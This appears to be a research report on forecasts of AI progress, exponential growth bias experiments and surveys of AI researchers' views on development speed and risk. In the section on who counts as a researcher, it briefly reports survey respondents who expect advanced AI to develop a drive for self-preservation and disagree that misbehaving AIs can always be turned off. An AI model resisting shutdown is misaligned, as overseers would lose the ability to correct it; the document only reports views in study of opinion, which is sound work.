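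The working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, while the forecasts were of the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was almost eleven times the 80% one. If the same ratio held for Astra, a 40-hour week would correspond to about 3.7 hours at 80%, slightly more than any group's median forecast for the end of 2026. This estimate is probably low, because Opus 4.5 was unusually strong on long tasks compared with short ones.

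Projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, give higher figures. Naam compares the companies' internal data with 80% horizons projected from this index, and the ratios imply projected horizons of nearly 9 hours for OpenAI's systems and about 6 for Google's. Starting from Mythos's 3 hours 6 minutes in May, reaching eight hours takes 1.4 doublings. That would happen by early October 2026 at the recent rate, or by the end of January 2027 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Unless progress on METR's tasks stalls abruptly, the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 will be about a year too late, the experts' 2030 about three years and the public's 2037 about ten.

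AI does less well on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. On research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded 35% of the time in October, up from 13% in March. Respondents who took "software tasks" to mean ordinary work in a software company, with its half-explained requests and old code, were judging harder tasks than the ones METR measures. A late date seems more reasonable on that reading, although the rise from 13% to 35% took only seven months.

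### How expectations moved in nine months

Wave 8 repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

Over nine months the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from a "technology of the decade" to a "technology of the century". Many individual forecasts moved more than the averages did, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

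METR's 80% horizon for Anthropic's strongest tested model rose from 27 minutes to more than three hours in the same period, though METR changed some of the tasks during that time. The public may not have noticed, or may have noticed and thought it made little difference to society. The scale measures importance, so a person can believe that AI is improving very quickly at programming without expecting it to matter as much as agriculture. The superforecasters changed their views most, which fits their reputation for responding to new evidence.

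### Experts have also been too slow

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists predicted events over the following years and decades. One question asked how well the best AI would do by mid-2025 on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Specialists had given the actual result a probability of about 21%, and superforecasters about 9%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which both groups had considered even less likely. Specialists had given it a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

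One such surprise proves little, since events with a 9% chance do happen. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because a single mistake about how quickly language models would improve could have produced them all. The tournament also shows that a good record in forecasting politics doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI, since its superforecasters expected slower progress than the specialists did. By Wave 8, however, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did.

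People who follow METR's measurements closely have made the same error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made when Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon, at about five hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, scored about 12 hours. The horizon of a working week reported in November is at the upper edge of the range considered likely. The forecast was too low even though it allowed for growth somewhat faster than the long-run trend.

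### The disputed question about rapid progress

The institute misreported the question behind LEAP's most quotable result. It announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. The question was actually what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030, over "slow" and "moderate", as the best description of what had happened.

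These are different quantities, as titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also think there is a 90% chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their probability that most of the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. LEAP asked for a third quantity, the expected share of the panel that would choose "rapid". The question was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means.

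The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It also updated the forum version of *Introducing LEAP*, although a copy on LessWrong still has the old wording. Ezra Karger of the institute defended the format, arguing that researchers can score a prediction about the panel, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid". Karger added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. That defence is reasonable, but titotal proposed a better remedy, which is to ask people directly what they believe and add a question that researchers can score.

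Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Respondents who expected less than that had no suitable option, and the high baseline may have pulled answers upwards. The time horizon questions avoided both problems because they asked for a number and a date.

### What people know about AI today

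People's poor long-range forecasts could come from not knowing what AI can already do, but pollsters have hardly tested this. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Pew's February survey asked which technologies people first associated with AI, about three in ten named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. The question has no wrong answers, but the results suggest that many people take "AI is advancing" to mean that chatbots are getting better, and that hardly anyone thinks first of systems that write software or do research.

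The share of adults who say they have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, then barely changed in 2026, at 48%. About half of adults still say they have heard only a little. 18% were very or extremely confident in using a chatbot, and 51% didn't use one at all.

In April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for. Only 34% correctly chose "large language model", the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and 48% weren't sure. Among Generation Z, 60% answered correctly, compared with 18% of baby boomers. Even among people who use AI every day, the share was only 41%. But the question is a poor test of understanding, because people can delegate hours of work to an AI without knowing the abbreviation, and those who know it may have no idea what the latest models can do.

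Neither poll asked people to compare AI at two dates, so neither measured perceived pace.

### Are people judging AI by old chatbots?

In an April 2026 post, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and former head of AI at Tesla, offered an explanation for what he called a "growing gap in understanding" of AI's abilities. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, Karpathy thinks many people base their view on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. The post, quoted in Willison (2026), contrasts OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles very simple questions, with its most expensive coding model, which can spend an hour reorganising an entire body of code. Willison adds that the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, so it was running on a model about two years old.

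Karpathy gives two reasons why progress has been so uneven. Software can automatically check whether a program passes its tests, which makes coding well suited to reinforcement learning, while the quality of an essay is much harder to score. Businesses also pay more for coding, so AI companies assign more staff to it. Someone who uses AI for recipes and letters will see less of the improvement than a programmer does.

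Usage data broadly fit this account. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about 6%. It adds that people running coding agents are a small fraction of those subscribers, but gives no number. YouGov found that 18% of Americans used AI daily (a heading on its page wrongly says more than four in five, which is close to the 81% who had ever used it). Of the chatbot uses YouGov listed, the most common were summarising long texts (25%) and finding recipes (19%). Most people (56%) would not let an AI agent shop for them at all.

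These figures show that few people use the strongest tools. Free users don't necessarily have old models, because companies also update their free services, and some people who pay nothing themselves have better tools through work. The figures also don't show whether the tools people use are related to the progress they expect. To test that, LEAP would have to compare the forecasts of free users, paying users and people who run agents, ideally among people of the same age and education.

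Some of LEAP's results count against Karpathy's explanation, at least as the main cause of the gap in forecasts. The public's forecasts for the end of 2026 were close to the experts', but they should have been much too low if people simply had an outdated picture of AI. Experts with better access to tools didn't clearly forecast differently from other experts either. In the first three waves, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found significant differences in only 7.8% of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce. Industry staff presumably had the best access to new systems, yet their forecasts were similar to those of economists. However, those waves took place in 2025, when coding agents were far weaker, and most of the experts may already have had good tools.

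Karpathy's point about uneven progress has better support. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may still be improving at such tasks, since METR's earlier work found similar exponential trends outside programming, starting from different levels. But a person who finds a chatbot's advice only a little better than last year's may be judging it correctly, and be wrong only in assuming that AI has improved as little at everything else.

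## Experiments: why people misjudge fast growth and what information changes

One possible reason for the public's low long-range forecasts is exponential growth bias, the tendency to extend a steepening curve as if it were nearly straight. Psychologists have studied this bias since the 1970s, and in 2020 researchers found that correcting it in people's estimates of coronavirus spread raised support for social distancing. Experiments on AI have had weaker results. Some changed how worried people were or which policies they wanted, but almost none measured behavior, and in the largest, the effect on policy preferences had disappeared two months later.

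### How people extend a curve

In a classic experiment published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first five yearly values of a fast-growing index and asked them to predict the tenth intuitively. Nine in ten gave less than half the correct figure.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, use the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 as an example. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches 22,026. If the true multiplier is e^b, people behave as if it were

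αe^(βb)

where α is close to 1 and β measures how much of the growth they take into account. For most people in the 1975 experiment, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, the multiplier in the example shrinks from 2.72 to 1.22, and the forecast from 22,026 to about 400. Even a straight line does better, since adding the last increase (93) five more times gives 613.

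Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that showing people more of a series does not help them predict how it will continue. It does help to invert the series so that it falls, for example by showing land per person instead of people per square mile. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series like this, the best quarter of them predicted correctly.

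Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, describes the 1975 experiment as flawed research that became influential anyway. One difficulty is that five numbers don't determine the sixth, so a person who expects growth to reach a limit has not made an arithmetical mistake. But people also guess too low when researchers tell them the rule. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele asked how many infections there would be if 974 cases grew by 26% a day for 30 days. The answer is 999,253, and the median guess was 15,000. Other participants learned instead that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same speed, and their median guess was 256,000. METR reports doubling times, which are therefore probably less misleading than an annual growth rate would be. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 participants, people also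 made much more accurate predictions from logarithmic graphs than from ordinary ones.

Schonger and Sele also asked participants how many infections would be avoided if daily growth slowed from 26% to 9%. The right answer is about 986,000, but the median guess was 8,600. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, they report that 66% of participants who saw growth rates gave a lower number than their own forecasts implied. If people make the same mistake about AI, they will underestimate both how far it will advance without a slowdown and how much a slowdown would change.

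The bias matters only for quantities that grow by a constant proportion. METR's time horizon has grown this way, but Google's internal index rises by a fairly steady number of points a month, so it is sensible to extend it in a straight line. Straight-line thinking also cannot explain all of the public's error about the time horizon. A straight line from 1.5 hours in April 2026 through the public's forecast of 3 hours at the end of the year reaches 8 hours in spring 2029, eight years before the public's median date.

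### Correcting the bias during the pandemic

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. Participants first estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 46%.

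In the next experiment, randomly chosen participants read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a constant pace, when in fact cases were doubling every three days. These participants judged the growth more accurately and supported social distancing more (p = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 2% of the time). However, the warning also contained an alarming fact, which might have raised support by itself.

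The last experiment addressed this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. All participants then estimated the number of cases 15 days later, but some were told to do so in five steps of three days. This group's final estimates were 173% higher than the other group's, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). The researchers changed only how well people understood the speed, so this is the best evidence that understanding speed can affect policy preferences. However, the article's main text does not report how much support rose.

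In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (2021), Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated the last experiment with 124 German students in November 2020. The students read that US cases had gone from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days, and estimated the total 15 days later. Five doublings give 1.6 million, while adding 25,000 every three days gives only 175,000. Students who received the step-by-step help gave estimates 142% higher than the other students did. They were also more supportive of limits on social contact, but not significantly more supportive of closing restaurants, requiring masks or moving some teaching online. With about 60 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect, but a significant increase in support for only one of four measures is weak confirmation. They also suspect that 10–15% of the original American participants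 answered carelessly, which would have pushed the estimates up.

Lammers and colleagues think their correction worked because the virus was personally relevant and constantly in the news. That may not be true of AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing for the Seismic Foundation and other groups that work on communicating AI risk, list exponential growth bias among the barriers to people engaging with warnings of extinction. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have run the matching experiment, in which everyone would learn METR's latest time horizon and doubling time and only some would get help working out what those figures imply.

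### Changing the date when AI arrives

The most similar experiment on AI varied a forecast date instead of a growth rate. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, to arrive in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and answered questions about their worries and about policy.

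According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the groups that had read any of the three forecasts, those readers were more concerned about unemployment than people who had read none, but their policy preferences were no different.

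The 2060 forecast was the only one that significantly raised worry by itself. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that a distant date may have seemed more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, the experiment doesn't show how people would react to an early date they believed. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 610 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of three or four percentage points.

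The design usefully changes the timing while keeping the danger constant, but when AI will have some effect is a different question from how fast it is improving. A person can believe that AI will replace workers by 2030 without any idea of how much it improved last year.

### Warnings and political messages

Most other experiments have varied how dangerous AI sounds. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from problems such as biased algorithms. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not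 substitutes*, Hoes says the 10,800 participants consistently put current threats first. With a sample that large, the study is unlikely to have missed a substantial distraction effect, at least from a few headlines. But it measured concern, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of risk compete for political attention.

People who know the subject may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that short readings on AI risk did not significantly change the views of people with training or work experience in machine learning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of existential risk among 89 people at a public event at Harvard rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. But these people had chosen to attend and were already very worried, and there was no comparison group, so some of the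 rise may have come from answering the same question twice.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, went beyond concern to ask about policy. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement in which a fictitious politician described the economic effects of automation and AI and promised matching policies. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between these people and those who read no statement.

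| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Were willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

Among people who read no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, so the pessimistic statement raised that share by about a tenth. Support for particular policies depended less on which statement people read. All three slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, which suggests that thinking about the subject mattered as much as what the politician said.

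The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. A small effect could have gone undetected in this smaller sample, and the American election and the fall of the German government had happened in between. Still, reading one statement once evidently had little lasting effect. People who follow the news see such messages repeatedly, and the experiment did not test the effect of repetition.

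### Showing people what AI can do

Direct experience might be more persuasive than someone else's forecast. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia tested this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Everyone did three office tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

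People who had used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs. They were more likely to think AI was good for them and for society, less likely to see it as a threat to humanity, and less supportive of government limits on it. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they thought they would gain from AI but worried about others who would not.

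Seeing what AI can do therefore does not automatically make people want to restrain it. By contrast, a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that Americans who knew more about current AI capabilities were more likely to support stronger regulation. This is only a correlation, and people who already worry about AI may read more about it. However, the British participants all had ChatGPT accounts and used the AI of 2023 as a helper. Watching a 2026 agent finish a week's work alone might well have a different effect.

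Seeing what AI can do also seems to affect people's policy preferences. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2022 experiment on automation by Gallego and others, in which information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensating the people it harms. However, they also cite 2022 studies by Zhang in which information about automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences.

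### From stated support to action

There is almost no evidence that information changes behaviour towards AI. Battiston and colleagues came closest to testing this, because they used real petitions on Change.org. Nearly 43% of respondents said they would sign, but only about 3% of the whole sample did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The survey company did not let the researchers put the petition link next to the question, so people saw it only at the end, which may have reduced the number of signatures. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether any message narrowed the gap between intention and action.

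The coronavirus experiments measured support for distancing, but not whether people stayed at home. There is better evidence of real consequences in personal finance, where studies cited by Jäckle and Ettensperger link exponential growth bias to savings and debts, and find that teaching can reduce some of the effects. Savers lose money through their own misjudgement and can correct it themselves, but someone who realises that AI is improving faster than they thought has no such simple remedy.

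It may be easier to look for an effect in personal decisions. A registered trial, *Anticipating AI*, concerns how beliefs about technological progress relate to decisions about learning. Its researchers scheduled it to run from July 2025 to September 2026.

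## Surveys of AI researchers: how many are worried about the pace

Many AI researchers are wary of rapid AI development, but the surveys from before 2026 did not find a majority in favour of slowing it. In 2023, slightly more researchers wanted faster progress than slower progress. A small survey in October 2026 found more than half in favour of slowing or stopping the most advanced work. These results depend heavily on who counts as a researcher and how the question is worded. They also provide little evidence about whether researchers think they could change the pace.

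### The largest survey

A team at University College London (UCL) ran what it believes is the largest survey of AI researchers, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team found 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers posted in a public repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The reported response rate is higher, at 7.6%, which matches the share who started the questionnaire.

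The papers covered AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Their authors included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, so probably few of them were building frontier models. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. They came from 92 countries, though the questionnaire was only in English.

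Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (April 2025) reports that 54% of the researchers surveyed thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% thought the risks were greater.

### What worries researchers most

The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It received 3,718 answers and assigned each by hand to up to three of 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

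Only 1.6%, or about 60 people, named the speed of development, and 1.0% worried that progress would stall. To illustrate the "speed" category, O'Donovan and colleagues quote a respondent who complains that industry is putting AI into almost everything, which is a worry more about adoption than about how quickly the best systems improve.

Existential risk came first for 3.4% of respondents. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this as a corrective to media hype. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. The figure depends on how the team divided the categories, because it counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, the total would be 12%, which is still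 a minority but several times larger than 3.4%.

Respondents also have to rank their worries, so their answers don't measure how strong any worry is. A researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance of human extinction may still name misinformation because it is already happening. Another may fear mass unemployment because AI is improving faster than people can retrain, but their answer would be counted under jobs, not pace.

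### The AI Impacts surveys

Closed questions about extinction give a very different impression. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who had published AI papers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more.

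These results are compatible with UCL's, because half of all researchers could think extinction has a 10% chance while only a few name it as their greatest worry.

Researchers' concern has not risen steadily. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the median researcher surveyed in 2016 gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome and a 20% chance to an extremely good one. The median for an extremely bad outcome was again 5% in 2023, and the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Even so, 70% of the 2023 respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

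The 2016 survey also asked researchers which half of their career had seen faster progress, a rare measure of how they perceived the pace. Most (65%) chose the second half, 24% said the two were about equal, and 11% chose the first. The answers are hard to compare because half a career might be two years for one respondent and twenty for another.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that when AI Impacts asks researchers for probabilities, it treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers also object to the group's funding links with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts itself warns that a question's wording greatly affects the answers. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk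 from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The median may have stayed at 5% for seven years partly because respondents were drawn to a small round number.

### How fast researchers want AI to develop

The best question about preferred speed comes from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It asked researchers what speed of global AI progress over the following five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. Just under 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster.

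The instruction about all projects removes a common reason for opposing a slowdown, the fear that rivals would pull ahead. Even so, only about a third of researchers wanted slower progress.

UCL instead asked researchers whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". According to Tech Brew, four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. Tech Brew's article and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) both describe the same 4,260 responses as O'Donovan and colleagues, so the three publications count as one piece of evidence. The wording is also extreme, so a researcher who is content with the present speed, or would like it slightly faster, could easily reject it.

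A survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence produced a more cautious result. It had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. But the word "acceptable" makes the first option hard to reject, much like "careful" in Fox's poll of voters.

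The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. If the two articles describe the same survey, at least a tenth of the researchers wanted development stopped.

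| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | View of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | October 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 38% faster |
| UCL, in Tech Brew | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | about 40% against "as quickly as possible", 29% for |
| Cybernews, in Playtech and Sandle | October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | nearly 40% for slowing, more than half for slowing or stopping |

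The rise from 35% in 2023 to more than half in 2026 may reflect a real change in opinion. The later survey had only 103 respondents, so chance alone could move its figure by about ten points either way, which is not quite enough to explain the difference. But the surveys' methods might explain some of it, since AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an option and the two surveys recruited people differently.

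About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others that also found mixed views, with 41% seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

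### Inevitability and the wish for speed

In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were significantly more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

One explanation is that belief in inevitability weakens the case for restraint. A researcher who thinks AGI is coming anyway may conclude that delay only postpones the benefits or lets someone less careful build it first. The influence could also run the other way, since people who want to build something quickly have a motive to believe that nobody could prevent it. Or a separate trait, such as optimism about technology, could produce both opinions.

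A made-up example shows how the third explanation would work. Suppose that 70 of 100 optimists think AGI is inevitable and 50 want maximum speed, while 30 of 100 pessimists think it is inevitable and 10 want maximum speed. Suppose also that the two opinions are unrelated within each group. Of the 100 people who think AGI is inevitable, 38 will want maximum speed (half of the 70 optimists and a tenth of the 30 pessimists), compared with 22 of the other 100. The two opinions are correlated overall, although neither affects the other.

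Tech Brew reports that people who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to see more benefits than risks, which is some evidence for this explanation. The survey can't rule out the other two explanations. A better test would be to give a random half of researchers a good argument that governments could prevent AGI, then ask all of them how fast AI should develop.

About 5% of people who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. People who doubted that AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Believing that AGI is inevitable therefore seems to be partly a judgement about how powerful AI can become, which could make a person either more enthusiastic or more afraid.

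The question also included no date for AGI and no definition of it. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 can call it inevitable and still think companies or governments could delay it by decades.

### Experts compared with the public

The Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to AI experts and the public in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,013 experts living in the United States, all authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences, and 5,410 adults from Pew's probability panel. Pew surveyed the experts between August and October and the public in August. It could not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession.

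The experts were much more hopeful than the public. Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public, while 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* found that 20% of experts believed AI will cause major harm to humans, compared with 35% of the public.

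The two groups nearly agreed on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would do too little than that it would do too much. An expert can evidently be enthusiastic about AI and still want firmer rules. Pew did not report a question about the speed of development, so the comparison can't show whether experts are less likely than the public to think AI is moving too fast.

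### Who counts as a researcher

Pew drew its "experts" from conferences that covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering, so they include people who have never trained a model. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, but it would have been about 50% if half of the experts had been women.

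Safety specialists differ even more from their colleagues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Severin Field's survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. The table shows their average agreement with two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
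|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field found that opinions clustered around two views of AI. People who saw it as a controllable tool tended to want AGI soon and to think the risks were overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and gave more weight to precaution. Safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while industry staff were more divided.

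The percentages Field gives for each profession imply groups of only about eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

Field also found that people who knew less about safety research were less worried, and suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the terms. Field's experiment with short readings did not significantly change participants' views, so it gives the explanation little support.

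Despite these disagreements, 77% of respondents said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, so some respondents must have believed this and still said researchers should be concerned. Agreeing that researchers "should be concerned" is therefore a weak measure of alarm.

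Employees of frontier AI companies are the hardest group to assess. They know the most about unreleased systems, but none of these surveys appears to report their views separately, and a category such as "private company" also includes people who build shopping recommendation systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than people at frontier companies. A survey of mostly academics may therefore understate how fast the people closest to the work expect AI to improve.

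### Who answers, and when

The UCL sample is so large that chance would move its results by only about 1.5 points. A larger error could arise if the researchers who replied differ from those who did not. If opponents of maximum speed were twice as likely as everyone else to complete the survey, the observed 40% would mean that only 25% of invited researchers held that view. If they were half as likely, the true figure would be 57%. Nobody knows which way the bias runs. Worried people may be more eager to answer, or they may be tired of surveys about AI risk.

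More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a July 2026 statement on preparing to pace automated AI development, as Shivam reports in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The number of signatures shows that concern is widespread inside the companies, but not what share of employees are concerned, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed or never seen the statement.

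Most of the surveys are also old by the standards of the field. As Tech Brew points out, UCL's fieldwork came before reasoning models, and METR's time horizon has since grown from minutes to roughly a working week. A researcher who was happy with the "current speed" in 2023 may not be happy with today's. The Cybernews survey is recent enough to capture such a change, but its sample is too small to measure it well.

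### Researchers' sense of influence

Surveys have measured researchers' concern about the pace of AI progress far better than their sense of influence over it. None of these surveys appears to include a question about whether researchers could slow down their own project, their employer or the field.

Pew came closest by asking how much control people felt they had over whether AI is used in their lives. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of experts and 59% of the public felt they had little or no control. Another 23% of experts and 14% of the public felt they had a great deal or quite a bit. More than half of each group wanted more control. Experts at companies were no more likely than those at universities to feel in control.

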